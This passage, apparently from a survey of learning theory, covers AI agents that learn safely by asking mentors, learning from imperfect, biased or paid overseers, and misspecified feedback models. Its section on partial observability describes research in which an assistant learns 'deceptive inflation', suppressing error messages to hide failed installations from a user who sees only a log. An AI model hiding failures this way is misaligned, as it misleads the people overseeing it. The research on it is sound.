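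For example, suppose L is 1 and the robot asks 10,000 questions in a million rounds. There are then 100,000 sections, and it can ask in at most a tenth of them. The robot takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each adding an average of 1 in 400,000 to the risk. The regret is about 1.1, which leaves a survival chance of about 32%. If the robot still asks T^(2/3) questions over a billion rounds, it asks a million, and its survival chance falls to about 2%.

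The corollary's worst case changes with T. For a larger T, it uses a mentor whose rule has more sections, so the robot can never catch up. The corollary therefore doesn't imply that a robot with one particular mentor will eventually fail. If her rule stayed at 100 sections, a few hundred questions would probably cover them all.

### Mentors whose rules can be learned

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. They assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class has a finite dimension in one of two senses. For example, the mentor might give the tablet whenever the father's blood pressure is above some level that the robot doesn't know.

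The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every combination of actions. For threshold rules it is 1. Some threshold rules give a tablet at a reading of 0.5 and others don't, but none gives one at 0.5 and withholds it at 0.6.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The adversary picks each input after seeing the learner's earlier guesses, and reveals the right action after each new guess. Its answers must all be consistent with at least one policy in the class. If there are only 25 possible thresholds, the dimension is 4, because a learner that always predicts with the majority eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates with each mistake, leaving at most 12, then 6, 3 and 1. If the threshold can be any number, the dimension is infinite, because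 the adversary can always pick a reading in the middle of the undecided range and declare the guess wrong.

Plaut and colleagues prove the result for classes of finite VC dimension only when the inputs can't be targeted this precisely. They require the inputs to be σ-smooth, which means that no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if the inputs were spread evenly. With σ = 0.01, the inputs can be confined to 1% of the range, but no less. They leave open whether the result holds for every class of finite VC dimension when the inputs are fully adversarial. In the construction with f sections, the VC dimension is f, so it grows without limit as T grows.

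Their algorithm combines a standard learner with a rule for unfamiliar inputs. The learner, Hedge, keeps a weight for each candidate policy and in most rounds draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights. With a small probability p, the agent asks the mentor regardless of the input, and Hedge lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with her answer. Before taking an action that Hedge proposes, the agent searches a record of earlier answers for the nearest input at which the mentor took that action. If that input is farther away than a distance r, the agent asks her and adds the answer to the record. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

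Hedge keeps mistakes rare, and the record of the mentor's actions limits how much risk each one adds. If the agent acts differently from the mentor, the mentor must have taken the agent's action at an input within r of the current one, so by local generalization the mistake adds at most Lr to the risk.

The designer chooses a number ε, which sets p = 1/√(εT) and r = ε^(1/n). For a million rounds (T) and one measurement per input (n), Plaut and colleagues' choice gives ε = 0.0001, so p is 1/10 and r is 0.0001. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent asks 100,000 questions at random and 10,000 about unfamiliar inputs. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk if L is 1, so the regret is about 0.01.

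With n measurements per input and T rounds, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and factors for the dimension, the smoothness and the range of the inputs. Over a million rounds, going from one measurement to ten raises the number of queries from about 100,000 to about 720,000 and the regret from 0.01 to 0.52. A regret of 0.52 means that the agent's chance of survival may be only 60% of the mentor's, even though it asks her for help in nearly three out of four rounds. This happens because similar inputs become scarce as the number of measurements grows. The agent needs on the order of 100 examples to have one within about 0.01 of any new input when there is one measurement, and 10²⁰ when there are ten.

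These figures are a little optimistic because they leave out the logarithm in the regret. Including it raises the 0.01 to about 0.14. It also raises the 0.52 to more than 7, which makes the guarantee worthless. But the figures are upper bounds, so they don't show that an agent needs that many queries.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) has since reduced the number. If the agent checks itself in a share p of rounds, the earlier analysis allows for about 1/p² mistakes. The new one allows for only about 1/p, because the class of policies includes the mentor's own, which predicts her perfectly. A good learner therefore makes a limited number of mistakes that it notices, and it notices a share p of all its mistakes. The next table gives both sets of bounds for a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

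| Measurements per input (n) | Queries, earlier bound | Regret, earlier bound | Queries, later bound | Regret, later bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

The later paper allows slightly more regret in exchange for fewer queries, but this tradeoff alone doesn't explain the drop in queries. Under the earlier analysis, bringing the regret to 0.03 with one measurement would have taken about 75,000 queries.

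Computing time is a separate obstacle. Hedge needs a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and for VC dimension d the list can have up to (41/ε)^d entries. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, that limit is about 10⁵⁶, and the agent has to update every entry. The agent must also measure distances between inputs perfectly. Software for detecting unfamiliar inputs exists, but Plaut and colleagues say that whether the distances it measures satisfy local generalization is an open question.

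### Earning reward as well as surviving

A robot that only avoids catastrophe might do nothing useful. The later paper therefore studies Markov decision processes in which the agent can enter states it cannot return from. The agent gets no resets, and there may be infinitely many states. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start from the same state and then act separately. If the agent falls into a trap in the first round that the mentor would have avoided, its regret includes the reward it loses in every later round.

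Plaut and colleagues show that the survival algorithm already solves this problem. Local generalization now means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a state at distance r, the probabilities of the next states differ by at most Lr from those under the mentor's own choice. Each such mistake therefore has at most an Lr chance of sending the agent somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone. Even if that place is a trap, the agent can lose at most 1 in each remaining round, or T in total. So the lost reward is at most about T times the total added risk.

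The proof splits the regret into two parts. The first compares the states the agent visits with those the mentor would have visited, assuming the mentor acts in both. The second compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the states the agent visits. The first part is larger because it contains all the delayed consequences.

Regret and the number of queries both grow on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds (T) and one measurement (n), the lost reward is about 32,000 out of a possible million. For ten measurements it is about 534,000, and Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They also note that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, for infinite state spaces in which the agent can recover from any mistake. The known rate is therefore no worse with traps if the agent can ask a mentor for help.

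The result doesn't show the owner how to do better than her mentor. The agent uses only the answers it gets and ignores the rewards it earns, so it can't detect possible improvements on the mentor's approach.

### An advisor who is safe but not always right

Kosoy's agent can improve on its mentor, whom she calls the advisor. It knows the reward function and has a list of N hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and one of them must be true. There are finitely many states and actions.

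The advisor doesn't have to be good at the job, but she must be what Kosoy calls ε-sane. (This ε has nothing to do with the one above.) This means that she never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state there is some action she takes with probability greater than ε that is best in the long run. If there are no traps, even an advisor who acts at random can qualify. An agent that always delegated to her would be safe but might get very little reward.

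The agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never does anything unsafe. If not, the agent delegates. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise one far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate forever.

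Suppose the robot wants to give the father penicillin. Under one hypothesis, he is allergic to it and the advisor never gives it to him. Under another, he isn't allergic, penicillin is the best treatment, and she gives it at least 10% of the time. The robot delegates the choice to her. If she gives him penicillin, the allergy hypothesis is ruled out. If she gives him something else, the allergy becomes a little more likely, and 44 such choices in a row move even odds to about 100 to 1. The robot learns something either way, but slowly if the advisor rarely makes the best choice.

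Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not against the advisor. She discounts future rewards by γ per round, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds that matter, and scales the regret so that 1 is the most the agent could lose. For γ close enough to 1, the regret is below

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a constant, A is the number of actions and t measures how much a mistake can cost when the agent can recover from it. With high probability, the number of delegations is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), multiplied by another factor that depends on N, ε and A.

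If a million rounds matter, (1 − γ)^(−1/4) is only about 32. Delegation can be this rare because each hypothesis makes predictions about every state, so an answer in one state can rule it out everywhere. But the N⁶ term is a serious limitation. Leaving out the other factors, the regret bound becomes informative only when it falls below 1, which takes about 260,000 rounds for eight hypotheses and 10¹⁸ for 1,000. Kosoy expects that other forms of the bound are possible, such as one based on the number of states.

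### An agent that expects the worst

Cohen and Hutter allow the agent far more hypotheses. It has a prior over an infinite list of world-models, which can include every probabilistic world a computer could simulate, and another over policies the mentor might follow. What happens next in the world may depend on its entire history. The true world and the mentor's true policy must be on the lists, which is a mild assumption when the lists are this long.

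The pessimistic agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these worlds. Suppose dusting a shelf has an expected reward of 0.8 in a world with a posterior of 0.6 and 0.1 in a world with a posterior of 0.38, while leaving the shelf alone has an expected reward of 0.4 in both. With β = 0.5, the agent considers only the first world and dusts. With β = 0.95, it considers both and leaves the shelf alone.

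A pessimist never explores, so it relies on the mentor for new experience. In each round, it draws one world and one mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates the policy's value in that world. It then checks whether this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, and whether its own worst-case value is zero.

With probability 1, the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's in the long run, while the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time.

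This comparison starts from wherever the agent happens to be, however, so an agent that had already fallen into a trap would pass it too. Protection against traps comes from a different theorem. Take any event that has never happened, such as a fire in the house. Imagine a "doomed" world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens, and gives zero reward for ever after. If w is the prior probability of this doomed world, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event by an action of its own is at most

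(1 − β) / w.

Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the doomed world from the real one, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Because the real world is the true hypothesis, the chance that its probability ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. The doomed world therefore probably stays among the worlds the agent considers. As long as it does, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

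The designer doesn't have to list the disasters or know how to describe them, as long as a program within the computing limits of the agent's world-models could recognise the event. How close β must be to 1 depends on w, the prior probability of the doomed world. If w is one in a million and the designer wants the chance of a fire to be below 1%, then 1 − β must be below one in a hundred million. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the real world and the doomed world would both gain probability. The theorem doesn't distinguish between bad events and good ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot may also refuse to do something useful for the first time, such as cleaning the oven.

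Cohen and Hutter give no rate for any of these results. The agent could still ask infinitely many questions even though its probability of asking falls to zero, so the result does not limit how much of the mentor's time it needs. The agent is also impossible to compute in general, and they offer it as a model for practical approximations.

### What each guarantee requires of the mentor

| | What the agent needs | What the mentor must be like | Benchmark | Queries |
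|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | A learnable class of policies; a reliable measure of similarity | Follows a fixed policy in the class, with some minimum chance of survival in each round | The mentor | Order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), later T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Irreversible decision processes | The same | Follows a fixed policy in the class | The mentor | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth; finitely many states | Never enters a trap; sometimes takes the best action | The best policy | Order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
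| Pessimistic agent | Endless lists that include the truth; unlimited computing power | Follows some policy on the list | The mentor, from the agent's current position | Probability falls to zero, at no stated rate |

Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because a prior that includes the truth is usually too large to compute with. Their agent needs no prior, but it needs a measure of similarity that nobody yet knows how to supply, and the number of queries it makes rises steeply with the number of measurements.

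None of these agents can protect the father from a careless mentor. If the mentor has a 0.999 chance of getting him through each round alive, her chance of getting him through 1,000 rounds is 37%. An agent with a regret of 0.01 has a 36% chance, so it meets its guarantee almost perfectly, but the father will probably die. Plaut and colleagues argue that designers should use a mentor who is almost always safe, and that perhaps nobody should attempt an application for which no such mentor exists.

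A careless advisor could do even more damage in Kosoy's setting. Her agent treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it, however rarely. If the advisor accidentally gives the wrong medicine once in a thousand times, the agent may conclude that the medicine is safe and give it every day. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only unprecedented events, so once the mentor has started one fire, the theorem no longer limits the chance that the agent will start another.

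## Several overseers, many values and interested answers

A careless overseer does less harm if the robot can ask somebody else. It often can, since most households contain several people and companies that train language models collect answers from many annotators. But overseers differ in how much they know and how much they charge, and some gain by keeping the robot ignorant.

### Choosing whom to ask

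*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all the overseers want the same thing but differ in reliability and price. In each round of its model, the hidden-utility bandit, the agent either picks one of several options or asks one overseer. Each option produces an item at random from a distribution the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees the item but not its reward. If the agent asks an overseer, it pays her price and she compares two items drawn at random. Her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in reward multiplied by β, which measures her reliability. An overseer with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large β hardly ever makes a mistake.

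In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a PhD student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper suit her. Applied papers are worth 8 to her, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. At one conference, 80% of the papers are applied and the rest are theory, so a paper there is worth 6.6 on average. At another, 20% are applied and 80% are benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If applied papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the program should recommend the second conference. The program therefore has to find out how much more applied papers are worth to her than the other kinds.

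The most reliable professor, with β = 50, can't help with this because she prefers applied papers to benchmark papers practically every time, whether the gap is 3 or 1. A professor with β = 0.01 prefers them 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25% if it is 1, so her answers contain some information about the size of the gap. Freedman and colleagues point out that the noisier professor can therefore be the better one to ask. But by the two-hypothesis bound, she would have to give at least about 53,000 answers for an error rate of 5%, while a professor with β = 1 might need to give only 16.

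Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), keeps a posterior over the rewards and the options' distributions. It simulates possible futures to decide whether to pick an option or ask, and whom to ask. On 20 versions of the conference problem, with 1,000 rounds each, ATS earned more than algorithms that asked questions for a fixed period and then committed to an option. The fixed-period algorithms had to rely on the middle professor, whose answers are nearly random, which may partly explain their lower rewards. When the professor who answered was chosen at random, as usually happens when companies train language models, ATS typically failed to find the best conference.

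The agent may not know how reliable each overseer is. If two overseers compare the same pair of items many times, the log-odds of each one's answers equal her reliability β times the gap in reward. An overseer who picks the better item 88% of the time has log-odds of about 2, and one who picks it 73% of the time has log-odds of about 1, so the first one's β is twice the second's. As with a single overseer, the agent still can't tell whether the overseers are very reliable or the gap in reward is large.

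Freedman and colleagues also state an upper and a lower bound on the number of queries. Both depend on p, the accuracy of the least reliable overseer on the hardest comparison, and neither is right as printed in the 2026 version. If the agent needs r correct answers and wants to succeed with probability 1 − δ, the printed upper bound is

r(1 − p) / (p(1 − δ)).

For r = 10, p = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, this gives 7 queries, fewer than the 10 correct answers the agent needs. The quantity r(1 − p)/p is the average number of wrong answers that come before the last correct one. The proof applies Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that can't be negative reaches 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So the bound should divide by δ, and it should also count the correct answers:

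r + r(1 − p) / (pδ).

This gives 143 queries. It is a safe figure but a loose one, since 23 are enough.

The printed lower bound is the number of pairs of items multiplied by

log((1 − δ)/p) / log(1 − p).

To get it, the proof divides an inequality by log(1 − p), which is negative, without reversing the inequality. The result is a negative number of queries whenever the agent wants to be surer than a single answer can make it. The bound is meant to count the answers needed to hear the truth about each pair at least once. The chance that t independent answers are all wrong is (1 − p)^t, so the correct minimum for one pair is

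t ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)),

or 4 answers for p = 0.6 and δ = 0.05.

Even the corrected figure is a poor measure of learning, because the agent can't tell which answer is true. Someone who answers by tossing a coin five times also has a 97% chance of giving the right answer at least once. If the overseer is right 60% of the time, the agent needs at least 33 answers on average to work out which item she prefers, as before. The earlier bounds extend to several overseers if each combination of question and overseer is treated as a separate query with its own κ. If queries differ in price, the agent should compare κ per unit of cost.

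### Many labels with the same bias

Overseers can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study an agent that learns from the preferences of M sources, which may be annotators, experts or AI judges. The agent works for K episodes of H steps each. In every episode, it produces one trajectory with its own policy and one with a fixed reference policy, and each source says which is better.

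An ideal overseer would prefer the agent's trajectory with some probability p*, and a given source prefers it with probability p. For each source, the differences |p − p*| over all K episodes add up to at most ω, which Shi and colleagues call the imperfection budget. The regret measures how much less often the ideal overseer would prefer the agent's trajectory to the reference than she would prefer the best policy's, summed over the episodes. They prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order

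max( √(dHK/M), ω ),

apart from logarithmic factors and a ceiling of K. Here d measures how much there is to learn about, such as the number of actions.

The first term comes from a problem with one step per episode and d actions. The ideal overseer prefers one of the actions to the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ and is indifferent about the rest. All the sources are perfect, so ω is 0. Trying an action once gives M independent labels, which together provide information of order MΔ². If Δ is about √(d/(MK)), the agent can't reliably find the good action in K episodes, because it has only K/d episodes per action on average. It therefore loses Δ in a constant share of the episodes, for a total of order KΔ = √(dK/M). For the factor H, Shi and colleagues refer to standard constructions for longer tasks.

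Two actions are enough to produce the second term. In one world, the ideal overseer prefers the first action to the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ and is indifferent about the second. In the other world, the actions are swapped. In both worlds, the sources answer by tossing a fair coin. Setting Δ = ω/K keeps each source within its budget, because it is off by at most ω/K per episode. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so κ is zero and the agent picks the worse action half the time on average. It loses KΔ/2 = ω/2 in total.

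More labels reduce the first term because independent random errors partly cancel. They don't reduce the second, because a thousand coin tosses give no more information about the two worlds than a single toss does. If the sources were biased in different directions, their biases might cancel too, but the bound is for the worst case, in which they are all biased in the same direction.

With 10,000 episodes of one step, ten actions and a budget of 50, each source can be off by half a percentage point on average. Ignoring constants, the first term is 316 with one source, 158 with four and 50 with forty. Beyond about dHK/ω² = 40 sources, more labels don't improve the bound.

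Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret grows as √(K/M) + ω when the agent knows how its environment works. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was still very uncertain about, where a biased label would do the most damage. An agent that pools all the labels and treats their errors as chance can do much worse, with worst-case regret of order ω√K, or 5,000 in this example. Bias can push the true reward out of the agent's set of plausible rewards, and the agent then keeps acting on the mistake. If the agent also has to learn how its environment works, the upper bound gains a term that doesn't shrink as M grows, because forty people watching one trajectory provide no more data about the environment than one person would.

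The budget is a strong assumption. If an annotator always favours wordy answers by one percentage point, her total deviation grows in proportion to K, and so does the lower bound. Worst-case regret per episode can approach zero only if the average bias does too. The designer must also supply an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true value is higher.

### How much agents must say to agree

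In these models, information flows from the overseers to the agent. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) instead studies how much a group of people and AI systems must tell each other before they agree. There are M objectives and N agents, including the people. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents don't know the state, and they differ in their priors and in what they have seen. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

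For example, a robot and its owner estimate the value of polishing the floor today. If the floor is dry, the value is 0.9 with guests coming and 0.3 without. If the floor is damp, the value is 0.1 either way. The owner knows that guests are coming and thinks the floor is damp with probability 1/4, so she announces 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. She would have announced 0.25 if no guests were coming, so the robot learns that they are. The robot knows that the floor is damp and announces 0.1. It would have announced 0.9 if the floor were dry, so the owner learns that the floor is damp and changes her estimate to 0.1. They agree after two messages.

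Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. The square matches the number of pairs that must agree, which is N(N − 1)/2. With five objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, the expression is about 3,300 bits, leaving constants aside. Doubling the number of objectives doubles it, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

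This bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable and that designers should settle on a small set of objectives. The general bound supports this conclusion only if the list of values is astronomically long. A thousand values would take a thousand times as many bits as one, a lot for people answering yes/no questions but very little for computers. The number of people looks like a greater obstacle, since N² is a trillion for a million people.

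The number of possible states, D, can matter more than either. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, gives the case of one person, one robot and one objective. They can always agree within order

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages. If 40 yes/no facts describe the state, D is about a trillion. Agents who start with the same prior don't have this problem. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two of them need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is on the order of 1,000.

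The 2026 paper proves that some other methods also can't avoid the D in the first formula. Suppose each bit of a message can change the odds between two states by at most a fixed factor, and the agents first work out a common prior in a particular way. The minimum is then of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart their initial priors were.

Reaching agreement is a different task from identifying a reward. Nayebi's criterion requires only that the agents agree, not that they are right, so two agents who share a false belief already meet it and need no messages. Agreement may also come from the owner changing her mind, as she did about the floor, whereas a robot that identifies her reward treats it as fixed. The agents also have the same objectives and disagree because their information and priors differ, so the bound doesn't cover people who agree on all the facts and still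 want different things.

### Overseers who are paid by the answer

An overseer may also have reasons to prolong the questioning. In *The Human-AI Substitution Game* (Yan and Zhang, 2024), an expert earns a fee for each answer and expects the finished system to replace her. She may decline a question and forgo the fee, but she may not lie. Her contract pays her nothing at all unless the agent can identify the true hypothesis from the answers she is willing to give.

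Suppose a housekeeper is teaching a robot about 1,024 numbered objects. The owner wants to keep only one of them and wants the robot to polish every object up to and including that one. The robot could find that object in ten questions by asking whether to polish particular objects, halving the possibilities each time. But the housekeeper answers only questions about whether to keep a particular object, and the robot may have to ask 1,023 of those.

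Yan and Zhang use a construction of this kind to prove that refusals can raise the number of paid answers from order log n to order n, where n is the number of possible questions. The counting bound of log₂ N still holds, but the housekeeper turns an easy problem into version B by refusing the questions that would have let the robot come near that bound.

Her refusals give something away, however. Suppose the robot has three yes/no questions and five hypotheses left:

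| Hypothesis | Newspapers | Desk | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |

The robot asks about the newspapers and the housekeeper declines to answer. If hypothesis 1 were true, nothing she could say later would separate it from hypothesis 2, so she would lose her fee. The same goes for hypotheses 3 and 4. So hypothesis 5 must be true, and the robot has learned this for free.

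Yan and Zhang's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses the expert could still prove true, and asks the question that splits this list most evenly. If the best possible method needs C paid answers in the worst case, theirs needs at most C ln N + 1. It also limits the damage from an expert who breaks her contract. Once no hypothesis can be identified, the list is empty and the robot stops asking, whereas an algorithm that ignores what refusals reveal can keep paying. In one of their examples, such an algorithm pays for a number of answers proportional to n, while theirs pays for about log n.

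What the expert is paid for matters when the robot learns several tasks at once and each question has a part for each task. If she earns her fee for answering any part, she can sometimes stretch tasks that would each take one paid answer into as many paid answers as there are questions. If she earns it only for complete answers, and the tasks are unrelated, learning them together costs at most as much as learning them separately. A flat fee for finishing the work would remove her reason to stall, but she would still have reason to fear losing her job. The model also leaves out lies, which could do more harm than refusals because they might lead the robot to rule out the true hypothesis.

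### When overseers want different things

All the bounds so far assume one true reward, or one set of objectives that everybody shares. Suppose three people live in the house. For the first two, a quick clean is worth 1 more than a thorough one, and for the third it is worth 3 less. The robot can learn all of this and still not know which clean to choose. It should clean quickly if it goes by majority vote, but thoroughly if it adds up the rewards, because 1 + 1 − 3 = −1.

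A robot that treats the three as one person reaches yet another conclusion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the three choose the quick clean 73%, 73% and 5% of the time. The average is 50.3%, so the robot infers that "the owner" hardly cares, and more answers will only make it surer of this. Developers of language models commonly fit one reward to all their annotators in this way, although Freedman and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% to 37%.

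Treating the residents as imperfect sources doesn't help much either. An ideal overseer who goes by the sum of the rewards would choose the quick clean 27% of the time, and the first two residents each differ from her by 46 percentage points in every such comparison, so over 10,000 episodes ω would have to be at least 4,600. Shi and colleagues leave the case of several true objectives to future work, and Freedman and colleagues leave it to social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision.

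Once somebody has fixed a rule for combining preferences, there is again a true hypothesis, which is the result of applying the rule to what each person wants, and the bounds apply to it. The rule also affects how many questions the robot must ask. For a majority vote between two cleans, the robot only needs to know which one each resident prefers, and it can stop when two of them clearly agree. To add up the rewards, it must know how much each resident cares, on a common scale. The robot can't get that scale from comparisons unless it knows from another source how steady each person's answers are. Without that information, it can't work out which clean has the higher total, however many comparisons it asks for.

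## When the model of human feedback is wrong

Almost all the bounds so far assume that the robot knows how an overseer's answers depend on what she wants. Suppose it is wrong about this for one question. It asks its owner whether she would rather have quick cleans or thorough ones, and it assumes that she answers correctly 60% of the time. She would be happier with thorough cleans, but she judges from photographs, in which a quick clean usually looks better, so she answers correctly only 40% of the time.

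After 100 questions she has typically chosen the quick clean 60 times and the thorough one 40 times. Each quick-clean answer multiplies the robot's odds in favour of the quick clean by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each thorough-clean answer divides them by 1.5. The 20 extra quick-clean answers therefore bring the odds to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. After 200 questions the odds are about 11 million to 1, so asking more questions makes the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

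The robot will also think it has met its target. If it stops when one answer leads by 8, it expects to ask 37 questions on average and be wrong 3.8% of the time. It does ask 37 on average, but it is wrong 96% of the time.

The mistake can't be detected from the answers, because an owner who prefers quick cleans and answers correctly 60% of the time would answer in the same way. In general, the evidence favours the hypothesis whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the real distribution of answers, even when no hypothesis predicts them correctly. Here the divergence is zero for the wrong hypothesis and 0.081 for the right one.

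A more cautious robot could allow a 10% chance that her answers to this question are reversed. The same answers then fit two explanations equally well. Either she prefers quick cleans and answers normally, or she prefers thorough cleans and her answers are reversed. As the answers come in, the odds in favour of quick cleans approach 9 to 1 and stay there. This robot avoids false certainty, but it also can't become more than 90% sure when her answers are reliable.

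### Overseers who see only part of what happened

Photographs are one case of a common problem, which is that overseers see only part of what an AI system does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume the overseer follows the Bradley–Terry model, except that she compares the returns she expects given what she saw instead of the actual returns.

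In one of their examples, an AI assistant has to install two software packages, and the user sees only a log. For the second package, the assistant can attempt a normal installation, attempt one with error messages suppressed, or skip it. If the log has no entry for the package, the assistant may have skipped it or hidden a failure. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the user values a success at 6, a visible failure at −3, a hidden failure at −5 and skipping at 0. The table shows the average value of each choice, and the value it appears to have to users who are more or less suspicious of a log with no entry for the package.

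| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value, if she thinks 10% of silent logs hide a failure | Apparent value, if she thinks 70% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a normal installation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Attempts it with errors suppressed | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Skips it | 0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

The trusting user trains the assistant to hide its failures. With these numbers, a normal installation would look best to her only if she believed that more than 60% of silent logs hide a failure. More comparisons don't help, because they only measure the apparent values more precisely. In simulations of the example, Lang and colleagues found that the assistant's behaviour switched exactly at the level of suspicion their theory predicts.

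The assistant can also learn the wrong behavior when the user is too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant prints a long report, which the user would rather not read. If she tends to assume the assistant did nothing when the log shows no installation, it learns to print the report every time.

Lang and colleagues call hiding failures "deceptive inflation" and printing the unwanted report "overjustification". They prove that if the user always sees the same thing in the same situation, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of these, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The proof is short. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates what a policy achieves, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

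apparent value − true value = E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, so it looks better partly because the overseer overestimates it more, or its E⁻ is lower, so it gives up true value to look better.

Similar things happen outside toy examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

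If the assistant knew exactly what the user believes on seeing each log, it could correct for some of this. But Lang and colleagues show that some ambiguity can remain even then. Her answers depend only on her average return over everything she thinks might have happened, so changing the rewards doesn't affect her answers if all these averages stay the same. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, she will give the same answers whether the reward is 6 in both cases, or 1,006 with messages suppressed and −994 without. An assistant that learns the second pair of rewards will always suppress the messages.

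Unlike potential shaping, this kind of ambiguity changes which policy is best. It can also do unlimited damage, because however much the user would lose from a hidden failure, some reward function that fits all her answers makes suppressing the messages look worthwhile.

Lang and colleagues used four versions of their two examples to test a learner that takes the user's beliefs into account. The standard method failed in all four, while theirs found the best policy in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck because, under their theory, the answers left the reward ambiguous in that case too. They also construct a case in which some of the rewards consistent with the answers lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the user's beliefs.

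### Mistakes and wishes that fit the same behaviour

An overseer who sees everything may still choose badly. Suppose an overseer buys a lottery ticket every Friday. She may enjoy gambling and be choosing well, or she may want money and misjudge the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't tell from her behavior alone which explanation is right, even if it knows what she would do in every situation.

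Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. All the person's biases and errors belong to the planner. Some planner connects any behaviour to any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. So the owner might also want to lose money and be very bad at losing it, or want nothing and buy tickets by habit. Amin and colleagues could remove almost all ambiguity by watching an owner in every possible environment only because they assumed that she acts optimally. Without that assumption, more environments don't help, and neither does asking her, since her answers are also behaviour that some planner must explain.

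The possible loss is large. For any policy and any reward function R, the robot's regret under R is the gap between the policy's value under R and the highest possible value, and its regret under −R is the gap between that same value and the lowest possible value. The two regrets add up to the full range of values, so at least one is half the range or more. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.9 and both extremes are achievable, values under R run from −10 to 10, and every policy has a regret of at least 10 under R or −R.

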